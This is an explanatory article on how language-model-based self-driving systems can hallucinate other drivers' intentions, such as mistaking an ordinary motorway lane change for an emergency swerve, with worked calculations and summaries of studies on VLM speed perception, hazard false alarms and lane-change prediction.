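# How self-driving cars that use language models can misread a lane change as an emergency

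## What does it mean for a self-driving car to hallucinate another driver's intention?

A self-driving car's sensors can measure where another car is and how fast it is moving, but the system has to infer whether the driver means to change lanes, and why. Engineers have long used statistical models built for this purpose. In the past few years they have also turned to language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text. Developers now use them to describe traffic, to judge what other drivers are about to do and, in some designs, to choose the car's next move.

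Language models sometimes produce fluent statements that nothing in their input supports, a fault researchers call hallucination. Most discussion of hallucination concerns invented facts or objects, but a model in a self-driving car can also describe a real car, in the right place, and invent what its driver is doing or why. It might describe an ordinary lane change as an emergency swerve, and the self-driving car may then respond to a danger that does not exist.

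### From sensors to steering

A conventional self-driving system works in stages, starting with several kinds of sensor. Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) describe what each contributes in *All You Need for Object Detection*. Cameras supply detailed images, LiDAR (laser ranging) measures depth precisely, radar keeps working in rain, fog and darkness, and ultrasonic sensors cover the short distances needed for parking. Satellite positioning, motion sensors and wheel rotation provide the car's own position and speed.

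Perception software finds the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in this data. Tracking software links the detections over time. It identifies a shape in one camera frame and a slightly larger shape in the next as the same car, and estimates that car's speed. If the gap to the car measures 35.0 m now and 34.8 m a tenth of a second later, the gap is closing at 2 m/s. Prediction software then estimates what each tracked vehicle will do over the coming seconds. The planner uses those estimates to choose a path and a speed, and control software turns that choice into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers call the car running this software the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from the cars around it.

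A self-driving car estimates other drivers' intentions at the prediction stage. In *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms*, Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2020) reviewed 200 published models of driver behaviour and described them in one notation. Each vehicle has a physical state *x*, which consists of its position, orientation and velocity. Each driver has an internal state *b*, which includes goals, habits and a mental picture of the surroundings. State estimation means working out *x* from sensor data, intention estimation means working out part of *b*, and motion prediction means forecasting future values of *x*. The sensors provide direct evidence of *x*, but nothing on the car measures *b*, and Brown and colleagues call the thinking behind a driver's decisions "inherently unobservable".

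For that reason, an intention estimator usually outputs probabilities for a short list of manoeuvres, such as 85% that the car keeps its lane and 15% that it moves left. A few models in the review output only the most likely manoeuvre, which discards the uncertainty. An unqualified sentence from a language model, such as "the car is moving left", has much the same effect.

Errors made early in the chain pass to later stages, which can amplify noise from perception. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, list this among the main weaknesses of the modular design. They also point to hand-written rules and interfaces, which cope badly with rare and complicated scenes. Language models attract developers because of this second weakness. Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making*,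 describe the hope that models trained on very broad data will supply the "common sense" that existing planners lack.

### Where a language model can sit

The least disruptive way to add a language model to a self-driving car is to put it after perception and tracking, which stay unchanged. Software describes each tracked vehicle in text, such as "car 7, left lane, 35 m ahead, 28 m/s, moving right", and the model reads the text and replies with a decision. DiLu, one of the systems that Chakraborty and colleagues review, works this way in a simulator. It looks up similar situations in a memory of past drives, adds them to the description of the current one, and prompts the model to reason step by step. A decoder then converts the reply into one of a few actions, such as accelerating or turning right. Agent-Driver, also in their review, lets the model call separate software for detection, prediction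 and mapping before it writes a path. If following that path would cause a collision, the model revises it.

Other designs give the camera images to a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes pictures or video as input, and use its slower reasoning to advise a separate, faster planner. Hu and colleagues say the advantages of this split are that people can read the advice and the planner can still enforce physical limits and safety constraints. They cite InsightDrive, whose designers assigned the "why" of a manoeuvre to the VLM and the "how" to a conventional controller. Under this division, the VLM also interprets other drivers' reasons for their manoeuvres.

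A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs the driving action itself. Hu and colleagues write this as *a* = *H*(*F*(*x*)), where *x* is everything the model receives, such as images, an instruction and the car's own speed (not the physical state *x* above). *F* is the vision-language model, and *H* is the component that turns its internal representation into an action *a*. The action may be a list of points to drive through, a profile of speed and curvature over time, direct steering and pedal commands, or even words. Alpamayo 1.5, an open VLA from the chip maker NVIDIA, has 10 billion parameters. It first writes out its reasoning and then produces a path for the next 6.4 seconds, or about 190 m at 30 m/s, according to *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), a study of whether the reasoning and the path agree. The study uses the term "causal factor" for the reason in the scene that the model's written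 reasoning gives for a decision. Another driver's supposed intention can be a causal factor.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) places these designs in roughly historical order, from text-fed planners through advisory VLMs to integrated VLAs. The categories overlap. Agent-Driver, for example, reads text and still produces a path.

The language model's place in the system affects what evidence it receives, which matters when judging whether it has hallucinated. A model that works from a written record gets no information about debris on the road unless the record lists it. A VLM or VLA may have the debris in its images, unless a lorry blocks the view. The same sentence about the same car can therefore be supported by evidence in one system and unsupported in another.

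### An ordinary lane change

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling along a motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h). Another car doing 28 m/s moves into its lane 35 m ahead, so the gap is closing at 2 m/s.

The usual measure of urgency is time to collision, which Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests and rates new cars, defines as the time left before impact if both vehicles keep their present speeds. It equals the gap divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, which here is 35 / 2 = 17.5 seconds. When labelling model outputs that contained only "keep a safe distance", Nguyen and colleagues treated any time to collision above 2 seconds as a safe gap. The lane change's time to collision is almost nine times that cut-off.

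A second check is how hard the car would have to brake. To avoid contact, the ego vehicle has to lose its 2 m/s of excess speed within 35 m of relative distance, which takes a deceleration of 2² / (2 × 35), or about 0.06 m/s². Few passengers would notice it. The international rule for automated lane keeping, *UN Regulation No. 157* from UNECE, the United Nations body that maintains international vehicle rules, uses the phrase "imminent collision risk" only for situations that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot resolve, as quoted in WordDisk's *Collision avoidance features*. The example needs about a ninetieth of that deceleration. The rule covers the speeds in the example, because an amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the limit for such systems to 130 km/h.

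At 30 m/s, the ego vehicle covers the 35 m gap in about 1.2 seconds, while drivers commonly learn to leave two. There would be little room if the car ahead braked hard, so the ego vehicle should ease off and let the gap grow. Decelerating at a gentle 0.5 m/s² for four seconds would match the other car's speed and shorten the gap by only 4 m in that time.

Suppose the language model writes that the car is swerving around an obstacle, and advises hard braking. The car is real and its position and speed are correct, but there is no obstacle and the car is only changing lanes. Hard braking on a motorway creates its own risk, since traffic behind has to react to it. Regulators already treat needless braking as a defect. UNECE's (2021) amendment to UN Regulation 152, which covers emergency braking, requires designers to avoid triggering it when no collision is imminent.

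### What counts as a hallucinated intent

A hallucinated intent is an intention or action that a model attributes to a road user without support in the model's own evidence. It creates a false emergency when it makes ordinary driving look urgently dangerous. The swerve around the obstacle is an example of both.

This definition is narrower than most definitions of hallucination. Chakraborty and colleagues define a hallucination as an output that "conflicts with constraints or deviates from desired behavior in actual deployment", or is irrelevant to the task, though it may still sound plausible. They leave each developer to choose the constraints. Hallucinated intent violates one possible constraint, that whatever the model says another road user is doing or wants must be based on something in its input. They define plausibility in terms of phrasing, which helps explain why such statements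 convince people, since a baseless sentence about a swerve can be worded exactly like a sound one. One of their driving examples is GPT-4V, an early VLM from OpenAI, which added irrelevant or false details about other road users when the prompt had not mentioned any.

Several other faults can make the ego vehicle brake for no good reason, and they call for different repairs.

A phantom object is a vehicle or obstacle that is not there, and it can occur without a language model. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing an intersection. In about half of them, they corrupted the list of objects that perception passes to the control software, leaving the rest unchanged for comparison. They inserted vehicles that did not exist, deleted ones that did, blanked out part of the view, shifted positions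 by distance or by angle, and delayed the data. Phantom vehicles significantly raised the odds of a collision, while errors in distance shrank the safety margin without significantly increasing collisions. The paper classes all six distortions as hallucinations, though none involves a judgement about what a driver wants. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), uses the word in a similar way when it connects "ghost objects" with phantom braking and sudden swerving, although those ghosts come from large general-purpose models. Nguyen and colleagues also found that most of the hallucinations of a VLA named ORION were invented vehicles. A phantom object therefore differs from a hallucinated intent in what the error is about, whichever component makes it.

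To a passenger, a mismeasured speed can look just like a false emergency. If the tracker reports the merging car at 8 m/s instead of 28 m/s, the gap appears to close at 22 m/s, time to collision drops to 1.6 seconds, and avoiding contact takes nearly 7 m/s² of braking, well past the regulation's threshold. A language model that reads this record and calls for hard braking has drawn the right conclusion from bad data. The error is in the tracking, so improving the language model would not fix it.

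A forecast can also fail. A predictor might give a 95% chance that the merging car will hold its speed, and the driver might brake anyway, as should happen one time in twenty. In the notation of Brown and colleagues, the tracker was wrong about the present *x* and the forecast was wrong about a future *x*, while a hallucinated intent is usually a baseless claim about *b*, which nobody can measure.

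### Invented actions, invented motives and exaggerated urgency

The sentence about the swerve packs several claims together, and they fail in different ways.

"Swerving" describes how a car moves. If a model uses the word for a car whose track shows a smooth drift from one lane to the next over several seconds, the model has invented an action. Nguyen and colleagues found a blatant example, in which a VLA described a stationary car as overtaking. Errors of this kind are the easiest to catch because the description can be checked against the car's track.

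The phrase "around an obstacle" attributes a motive to the driver, and that motive can be baseless even when the model describes the movement accurately. People change lanes to reach an exit, to pass a lorry, to make room for someone joining, or out of boredom, and the positions and speeds may be identical in every case. A checker can sometimes refute an invented motive, for instance by finding an empty road where the obstacle should be. Often it can only establish that nothing in the input favours this motive over the others.

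The call for hard braking rests on a claim about danger. A model might correctly report a lane change and mention no obstacles, but still exaggerate the urgency by describing the car as cutting in dangerously. Exaggerated urgency is more a judgement about risk than about anyone's intention, so one could argue for leaving it out. It belongs here because the two judgements usually occur together. "Cutting in", for example, both describes what the other driver is doing and gives a reason to brake. Many of these cases can be settled with arithmetic, by checking the claim of imminent collision against the 17.5 seconds.

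The invented motive also makes the advice to brake hard sound reasoned, but it would not justify that advice even if it were true. The other car was leaving the neighbouring lane, so any obstacle it was avoiding would be in that lane, not the ego vehicle's. That would justify some caution about what the other car does next, but hard braking would need a separate argument.

Existing schemes for classifying hallucinations handle invented intentions awkwardly because they were designed for pictures. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) separates errors about which objects are present from errors about their attributes, including posture and direction, and from errors about relationships and events in the scene. *HalLoc* (2025), a dataset for locating hallucinations word by word, counts an action by a single object as an attribute and an action between two objects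 as a relationship. Under its rules, a wrongly "swerving" car would be an attribute error. "Around an obstacle", with no obstacle present, would count only as an invented object, since *HalLoc* excludes relationships involving nonexistent objects. Neither label records the motive, which is what makes the sentence alarming. Motives are also hard to annotate in images because they aren't visible.

### Hard cases

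Suppose a car in the next lane drifts towards the ego vehicle's lane at 0.3 m/s with no turn signal, moving 60 cm in two seconds. The driver may be starting a slow lane change, correcting for a gust of wind, or looking at a phone. Some of the models Brown and colleagues reviewed separate deliberate manoeuvres from unintended ones, and others have a category for emergency manoeuvres, so it is legitimate for a model to raise these possibilities. The
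evidence supports saying that the car may be changing lanes, but 60 cm of drift is not enough to say that it is, and nothing supports the claim that the driver has fallen asleep. A model should assert a claim only as strongly as the evidence supports it. "Cannot tell" is an acceptable answer, and the ego vehicle can leave extra room without knowing why the car is drifting.

Suppose that, in the motorway example, a ladder is lying in the lane the other car is leaving. A VLA with the ladder in its camera images writes that the car is moving over to avoid it. This is a good reading of the scene because the images support that motive. But any claim of urgency needs separate evidence, and the time to collision is 17.5 seconds with or without the ladder. The ladder is a reason to watch for other cars making the same move, and perhaps to slow a little more than usual.

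In the difficult case, the ladder is still on the road, but the model's input is now a written record that lists only vehicles. The model writes that the car is swerving around an obstacle, which is correct. By the definition above, this is still a hallucinated intent, because the model would have written the same sentence from the same record if there had been no ladder. Its output therefore can't help anyone tell whether the ladder is there. A definition based on truth alone would credit the model for being lucky when there is a ladder, then fault it for the same behaviour when there isn't.

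The objection does have some force, though, because human drivers are often right to infer a hazard they cannot see. If four cars in a row brake and move right at the same spot, something is probably lying there. Evidence in this sense is anything that makes a claim more probable, so a record that lists only vehicles can still support a claim about a ladder. Some made-up numbers illustrate how much support it can give. Suppose one lane change in a thousand avoids an obstacle, and 80% of those are abrupt, against 2% of ordinary lane changes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an abrupt lane change is evasive is then 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.01998), or about 4%. For a smooth lane change, it is about one in 5,000. On these assumptions, abruptness raises the odds of an obstacle about fortyfold, but a model that stated the obstacle as fact after every abrupt lane change would still be wrong about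 24 times out of 25.

Definitions like this are hard to apply because the labeller must know exactly what the model received, so researchers often use a simpler test. Nguyen and colleagues told their labellers (a panel of three language models, checked against a human) the true type and position of the one important object in each simulated scene, then asked whether the driving model's text invented anything. This test compares the text with what was actually in the scene, whereas the definition here compares it with the evidence the model had. The two comparisons will nearly always agree when a scene has a single object in plain view, but they may differ in dense traffic where lorries block the cameras.

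### Reading an emergency as routine

A model can also err in the other direction. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) edited recordings of real drives to place an object in the ego vehicle's path, close enough that the vehicle would hit it within half a second to two seconds if it drove on as recorded. One of the objects was a stationary car. They examined the written reasoning of two VLAs on 1,045 scenes from NVIDIA's driving data, with the ego vehicle travelling at between 5 and 40 km/h. Alpamayo 1.5 described the inserted car as stationary in only 33% of cases, and the newer Alpamayo 2 did so in 24%. Alpamayo 1.5 most often wrote that it should keep its distance, which makes sense when following a moving car but doesn't help when the car ahead is parked.

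Poor visibility does not explain this, because a standard object detector found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images across the whole benchmark. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that training may have left the models expecting any vehicle ahead to be moving. If so, the models assumed a car was driving along when it gave no sign of doing so. That would be a hallucinated intent just as much as the imaginary swerve is, although here the error hides a real danger. Making a model less likely to call anything urgent could reduce false emergencies but easily make this error more common, so a fair test of that change has to include parked cars as well as lane changes.

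## Why would a model take an ordinary lane change for an emergency?

Describing a parked car as moving and describing a lane change as a swerve are opposite errors, but they may have the same cause. A model that gets little usable information about motion from its input has to guess, and the guess can understate or overstate the danger.

In *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that normal lane-changing "might be mistakenly judged as an emergency obstacle-avoidance intent", which they give as an example of hallucination. They did not measure how often this happens or investigate why.

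Four explanations seem plausible, but some have stronger evidence than others. Researchers have measured how poorly VLMs judge the speed of other vehicles, and how little some models' answers depend on the image. No published test seems to show whether asking a model for a driver's motive makes it invent one. It is also a conjecture that training data contain too many dangerous situations, and some evidence suggests otherwise.

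### Too little information about motion

A picture of a car straddling a lane line could show it entering the lane, leaving it, drifting or swerving. These differ in how the car's position changes over time. A model given only the picture has little basis for judging what the driver is doing, and even less for judging why. An indicator light helps, but many drivers don't use one.

The differences between an ordinary lane change and an emergency swerve are also small from one image to the next. Suppose an ordinary lane change takes a car 3.5 m sideways in five seconds, while an evasive swerve covers the same distance in two. From 35 m behind, with images half a second apart, the car changing lanes shifts by about 0.6° between images and the swerving car by about 1.4°. The order of the images matters too, because the same images in reverse show a car moving the other way.

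*Speed in the Blind Spot* (Winter, Englmeier and Flohr, 2026) tested how well VLMs infer motion, using speed because it has a known true value. For recordings from nuScenes, a public dataset of urban driving, the models were asked how fast a vehicle marked with a green box was going, how fast the ego vehicle was going, and how fast the ego vehicle should be going three seconds later. In the main version of the test, they chose between "stopped" (below 1.8 km/h), "slow" (up to 18 km/h) and "moderate" (anything faster). Ten open models, with roughly 4 to 10 billion parameters each, received either one front-camera image or five images covering two seconds, except for one model that could take only a single image.

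The score, macro-F1, balances false alarms against misses for each of the three speed classes, then averages the classes equally. Random guessing scores 33.3%. Because 54% of the marked vehicles were stationary, a model that always answered "stopped" would be right 54% of the time but score only about 23%.

| Question | Best score from images alone | Qwen3-VL, five images | Probe of Qwen3-VL's last layer | Qwen3-VL after fine-tuning |
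|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle's speed | 43.3% | 30.5% | 41.1% | 71.0% |
| Ego vehicle's speed now | 44.9% | 40.9% | 77.3% | 90.1% |
| Ego vehicle's speed in 3 seconds | 55.1% | 51.4% | 61.8% | 72.4% |

For other vehicles, the best model beat chance by only 10 points, using a single image. Seven of the nine models that could take five images scored lower with five than with one, and five of the nine scored below chance. Drawing the green box in all five images changed the average score by less than a point, so losing track of the marked car does not explain these results. When Winter and colleagues shuffled the earlier images but kept the current one last, the scores of the six models they tested usually changed little, so the models seem to ignore the order of the images. A model that ignores order would struggle to tell a car entering the lane from one leaving it.

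A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something, here the speed class, from the numbers in one of the model's hidden layers, while the model itself stays unchanged. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in that layer even when the model's answers don't reflect it. With five images, probes for the ego vehicle's speed scored between 74% and 82%, far above the models' answers, so the information was present but poorly reported. For other vehicles, even the probes scored only 29% to 50%. Probes recovered the marked car's speed better after a question about the ego vehicle (a median of 52.5%) than after a question about the marked car itself (39.2%).

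Numbers in the prompt had a much stronger effect than the images. When the prompt stated the ego vehicle's true speed, Qwen3-VL's score for that speed rose to 82.0%. When the prompt gave a speed from the wrong class, the median score across six models dropped to 11%, well below chance, so the images did little to correct the false number. The stated speed also affected speed estimates for other vehicles. With five images and a stated ego speed, those estimates had a median correlation of 0.84 with the ego vehicle's speed and only 0.34 with the other vehicle's actual speed.

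In the motorway example, this leak would do little harm. A model that assigned the ego vehicle's speed of 30 m/s to a merging car doing 28 m/s would miss the slowly closing gap but would not infer an emergency. The same error with a parked car would hide a real danger. The leak may partly explain why the VLAs tested by Theodoridis and colleagues so rarely described inserted cars as stationary.

A model would have to misjudge speed by a lot to create a false emergency. When Winter and colleagues asked for speeds in km/h, the best model was off by 10.5 km/h on average for other vehicles, compared with 11.7 km/h if it had answered 0.7 km/h every time. An error of 10.5 km/h, or 2.9 m/s, could raise the apparent closing speed in the example from 2 to 4.9 m/s. Time to collision would then drop from 17.5 to about 7 seconds, still well above the 2-second cut-off. It would take an error of about 56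 km/h to get below 2 seconds. Errors may well be larger on motorways than in city recordings, but weak speed perception probably doesn't produce the emergency by itself.

A model that cannot tell an abrupt lane change from a smooth one lacks the evidence that would rule out an emergency. On the made-up figures used earlier, it should put the chance that the car is avoiding an obstacle at the overall rate of one in a thousand. If it states as fact that the car is avoiding one, its confidence must come from something other than the car's movement.

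A language model that works from a written record avoids some of this, because the tracker supplies the other car's speed. But the earlier sample record for "car 7" doesn't include sideways speed, so a gentle lane change and a swerve would produce the same line of text.

Training can fix part of this weakness. Winter and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen3-VL separately for each question on about 20,000 nuScenes samples. Its score for other vehicles more than doubled, to 71.0%. The probe score also rose, so the model had both gained information about speed and become better at reporting it. In a separate run that trained the model to answer in km/h, the average error for other vehicles fell from 15.5 to 8.8 km/h, which is still more than the 7.2 km/h difference between the two cars in the motorway example.

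The gains from fine-tuning did not depend much on the order of the images. The fine-tuned Qwen3-VL scored 72.4% on the future-speed question with the images in order and 72.2% with the earlier ones shuffled. On the question about the ego vehicle's current speed, shuffling lowered its score by about 3 points. Winter and colleagues made this comparison only for these two questions, both about the ego vehicle.

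A probe of Alpamayo 1.5, a VLA that had already been trained extensively on driving, recovered other vehicles' speed from its hidden layers with a score of 60.7%, much better than for the general-purpose models. Yet the model's answers scored 29.7%. Fine-tuning raised the score for answers to 52.9% but barely changed the probe's score. The component that produces Alpamayo's path draws on the model's internal representations, so a poor verbal answer does not prove that the path will be equally poor.

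None of the three questions in these experiments concerns sideways movement, let alone a lane change, and two images a second is a low rate for judging a manoeuvre. Larger or proprietary models may do better. A probe shows only that information is available, and the model may not use it. Still, speed is easier to judge than intent, and the general-purpose models could barely judge other vehicles' speed without extra training.

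### Answers that owe little to the scene

When a question about traffic has a usual answer, a language model can produce that answer with little or no help from the image.

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, asked 12 vision-language models (VLMs) questions about driving scenes under 17 conditions. The models were given a clean image, an image with one of 15 kinds of damage (such as fog or a failed camera), or an entirely black image, which left them with only the text of the question. On open-ended questions about prediction and planning, OpenAI's GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score when the image was black. This is partly because another language model graded the answers and gave credit for coherent explanations.

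Multiple-choice questions about what a road user was doing leave less room for this, and the models differed on them. GPT-4o chose correctly 59.0% of the time with the image and 59.5% without it. The scores of three of the other six models also changed by no more than 2.5 points without the image, but Qwen2-VL-72B fell from 60.0% to 23.5%, so its answers clearly depended on the image. People scored 93.3% with the clean image.

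The questions named the camera and gave the object's coordinates in the picture, from which a model can guess how a vehicle in that spot usually moves. Xie and colleagues show GPT-4o making a similar guess even though it had the image. It wrongly judged what an SUV was doing from its location in the frame. In the motorway example, a mistake like that could lead a model to interpret a car at a slight angle across a lane line as swerving.

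The models could also detect that an image was too poor to use. When the question mentioned the damage, some answered that they could not determine what the object was doing, but without that reminder they tended to answer as though the scene were visible.

These models date from 2024 or earlier. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) ran related tests on six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, including more recent ones. They asked 26,788 yes-or-no questions about 520 images of bad weather and road junctions, including some motorway merges. The best model answered 78.3% of the weather questions correctly, but overall accuracy doesn't show how strongly some models favoured one answer. Moondream 2B was right on 76.0% of the questions whose answer was yes but only 46.5% of those whose answer was no. SmolVLM 2.2B favoured no, scoring 43.8% and 85.8%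 respectively. If a planner used these models to check whether the car ahead was making an emergency manoeuvre, Moondream might answer yes too readily, and SmolVLM might miss real emergencies.

Gangisetty and colleagues then added artificial fog, rain or snow to clear scenes and counted how often each model changed its answer. On average, the models changed their answers for 29% of image pairs, ranging from 13% for Moondream to 39% for PaliGemma 3B. Many answers should stay the same in fog, so this is not an error rate, but a figure as low as 13% suggests that Moondream was not processing the images closely. The models handled paraphrased weather questions fairly well, but when "not" was added to the question, five of the six scored between 37% and 52%, which is chance or worse. Only Qwen2.5-VL did clearly better, at 73.4%. Most of these models might therefore easily give the same answer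 to "should the driver brake?" and "should the driver not brake?"

The result closest to the imaginary obstacle comes from the models' explanations. Gangisetty and colleagues asked some of the models to justify their answers in cases that had proved difficult in the main test. When the answers were wrong, the models often gave general safety advice or cited hazards that were not in the picture, such as wet roads and blocked sightlines. When given a blank image, models often still confidently recommended a driving action. The researchers chose these difficult cases because models had failed on them, so the results show that models invent hazards but not how often.

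In the motorway example, the model detects a car crossing a lane line but has poor information about how quickly it is moving. The model might describe the car as "swerving", perhaps because of its angle. In ordinary prose, cars usually swerve to avoid something, so the model is likely to add "around an obstacle" and then advise braking. Each phrase makes the next more probable without any new evidence from the road. Neither study tested such a chain, so this account is an inference from the finding that some models answer with little reference to the image.

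### Prompts that ask for a motive

Some systems use the model to judge a driver's state of mind directly. In the design by Dong and colleagues, a language model labels a driver whose path conflicts with the ego vehicle's by style (aggressive, balanced or conservative), current action (such as steering or slowing down) and task (such as commuting, official duties or an emergency). Dong and colleagues also suggest that the model can judge whether a driver is anxious or about to give way. The labels affect how assertively the ego vehicle behaves, with task counting most and style least.

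Some of these labels have much better evidence than others. A vehicle's track can support the action label, at least if it includes sideways speed. A siren or flashing lights would support "emergency", but nothing about an ordinary car distinguishes a commuter from someone rushing to a hospital. Hesitation or repeated braking might be a sign of anxiety, but the driver might also be lost, tired or looking for a parking space. Cameras and radar can therefore seldom support the label that most influences the decision.

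Messages between vehicles can supply some of the missing information. Dong and colleagues assume that vehicles can exchange intentions, including through external displays, and a driver who announces an emergency gives the model real evidence of one. In the motorway example, the car sends no message, so the model's only evidence is the lane change itself.

A driver's style is hard to judge from a single manoeuvre. To take invented numbers, suppose that one driver in ten is aggressive, and that aggressive drivers cut in with a gap as short as 1.2 seconds in 30% of their lane changes, against 15% for everyone else. After one such lane change, the probability that the driver is aggressive rises from 10% to about 18%, so a model that labelled the driver aggressive after every such lane change would be wrong about four times in five. Several close lane changes by the same car would be much stronger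 evidence, provided the system kept a record of them.

The way the question is asked may add to the problem. Dong and colleagues don't include "unknown" in their style categories, although they acknowledge that the available information won't always cover all three labels. In their sample prompt, they tell the model that it is an experienced driver at an intersection, give an oncoming car's speed and direction, and say that the passenger is in a hurry. They then ask for the best action and the reasons for it. A model that has to give reasons will produce some even if the input doesn't contain good ones.

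There are good reasons to ask about other drivers' intentions. In simulated left turns across oncoming traffic at medium and high speeds, this system resolved conflicts about 35% faster than a simple car-following model did. But the test covered the whole system, including its messages to the other driver, so it doesn't show that the model judged style or task correctly.

Researchers don't yet know whether such prompts cause false emergencies. A direct test would give a model the same ordinary lane changes with and without a request for the driver's motive, and count the obstacles it invented each time. Such prompts cannot be the only cause, since GPT-4V sometimes invented details about road users without being prompted to.

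### Does the training data contain too much danger?

People rarely write about uneventful lane changes. Lane changes appear in crash reports, news stories and insurance claims because something went wrong, so a model trained on such text might associate them with danger more than real traffic justifies. Datasets for hazard recognition could strengthen the association because they deliberately collect dangerous scenes.

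The idea is reasonable, but there seems to be no direct evidence for it. Getting some would require either counting how often a model's training text presents lane changes as dangerous, or training several language models on different amounts of text about danger and then testing them on ordinary lane changes.

Driving video has the opposite bias. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports that the usual datasets contain hardly any collisions, and that the risky moments in them almost always end safely. The paper tests world models, which generate video of what may happen next, on 100 real accidents, starting half a second before impact. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in only 9% and 12% of cases. A new model, trained on a roughly even mix of nuScenes and a dataset of accident videos, did so in 86%.

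The same experiment gives limited evidence of how more dangerous footage in the training data might affect a model. On 50 uneventful clips from the accident dataset, the new model generated a false collision in 8%, compared with 2% for the older models, a difference of three clips. On 100 clips from nuScenes, no model exceeded 1%. In trials with a real van and a pedestrian dummy, the new model favoured braking too early in 3 of 30 decisions, each time just before the dummy began to cross. If accident footage made the model more prone to false alarms, the effect was small. The new model also differed from the older ones in ways besides its training data, and none of them is a language model, so the result applies only loosely to cars that use language models.

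Hazard datasets can be lopsided. *BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) presents 500 road scenes from Bangladesh, 89% of which contain a hazard by design. Three open VLMs judged whether a hazard was present with 88.0% to 89.2% accuracy, about what a model would score by answering yes every time. In one safe scene shown in the paper, all three reported a hazard. The dataset is a test set, and the models were not fine-tuned for it, so its imbalance cannot explain their behaviour. But a model trained on data with the same balance could learn to report hazards too often, because reporting one in every scene would earn a high score.

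In this test, human annotators labelled 41 of the 500 scenes as immediate risks and 404 as latent ones, meaning that danger might develop later. MiniCPM-V-4.6 exaggerated the urgency by describing every scene as either an immediate risk or both immediate and latent, although the annotators' labels are themselves judgements from single images. But two other models underrated severity. InternVL3-8B recognised none of the 58 scenes that annotators had rated as high severity, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised about 5% of them. A general excess of danger in the training data would not obviously explain both exaggerated urgency and underrated severity.

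Larger commercial models raise false alarms too. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as safety monitors that watch a video and decide every 0.3 seconds whether to issue a warning. Claude Opus 4.7 gave at least one warning in 81.9% of 105 clips of normal driving. It averaged 38.9 warnings per clip, or a warning at about one in three decisions, even though it was told in the prompt that normal traffic alone did not justify a warning.

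Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that routine driving, including merging, looks almost the same as the moments before a collision, and that the models do not do the reasoning about trajectories needed to tell them apart. This fits the speed experiments and does not require danger to be overrepresented in the training data. The same test gives another reason to doubt the data explanation. Opus 4.7 gave a warning at least a second before the accident in 84.6% of the driving clips that ended in one, while Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same developer, did so in 11.9%. The two models presumably learned from broadly similar text, so how readily a model gives a warning must depend heavily on something else.

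One possible cause is the wording of the question, since "hazard" on its own seems to fit many ordinary road scenes. In *Vision and Language* (2026), researchers searched driving videos for hazards using CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image. General captions such as "a driving hazard on the road" gave false alarms about half the time. When the researchers also required a match with a more specific category of hazard, the system gave no alarms in 70% of the normal clips, compared with 34% for the other versions they tried.

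When asked about movement, models tend to assume routine driving instead. Xie and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 kept answering "going ahead" whatever the damaged images showed, and they suspect that several other models relied on the same common answer. So a model may default to routine driving when asked what a car is doing, and to danger when asked whether something is wrong. This is a guess, because the evidence comes from different models and different scenes. If it is right, the same model could report an ordinary lane change when the planner queries it about what car 7 is doing, and a dangerous cut-in when the query is about the main hazard ahead.

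## How often do language models misread what other vehicles are doing?

No published study appears to have counted how often a language model mistakes an ordinary lane change for an emergency. Such a count would need a large set of lane changes known to be ordinary, and a model that could label them as something else. The closest studies lack one or the other. Some test whether a model can tell a lane change from staying in lane, but don't include "emergency" among the possible answers. Others test models on the ego vehicle's movements or on pedestrians. Nguyen and colleagues looked for invented actions in the reasoning of driving models, but not specifically in ordinary lane changes.

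In these studies, language models trained on exact vehicle tracks from motorways recognise lane changes with 97% to 99% accuracy, while general-purpose vision-language models given video often do little better than chance.

### Models trained on motorway tracks

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) presented what they believed was the first language model for predicting lane changes in *LC-LLM*. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on data from highD, a set of drone recordings of about 110,000 vehicles on German motorways.

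For each prediction, software described one target vehicle and its surroundings in text. The description gave the number of lanes, the target's lane, type and speed, and its positions over the past two seconds. It also listed the nearest vehicle in each of eight directions, for example a truck ahead at 86.90 km/h, 21 m away. The model replied with written reasoning, one of three intentions (keep lane, change left or change right), and the target's predicted position at four points over the next four seconds.

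The model learned to imitate reasoning that a program wrote using fixed thresholds. The program labelled sideways speed above 1.5 km/h "significant lateral movement", treated acceleration above 0.4 m/s² as high, and treated the lane as blocked if there was a slower vehicle ahead. These thresholds cannot separate an ordinary lane change from a swerve. The five-second lane change and the two-second swerve in the earlier example average 0.7 m/s and 1.75 m/s sideways, so both exceed the limit of 1.5 km/h (about 0.4 m/s) and would get the same label.

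The program also assigned motives by rule. If a vehicle moved left out of the right or middle lane with a slower vehicle ahead, the program labelled the move "Change to the left lane for overtaking". It labelled lane changes that fitted no rule "irregular", and none of its eight labels meant an emergency. The overtaking rule is a sensible guess, but nobody knew the drivers' reasons. When Peng and colleagues checked 100 of the model's explanations against the labels, it scored 97.2 out of 100. The model had therefore learned to reproduce the program's guesses about motive, but the score doesn't measure whether those guesses were correct.

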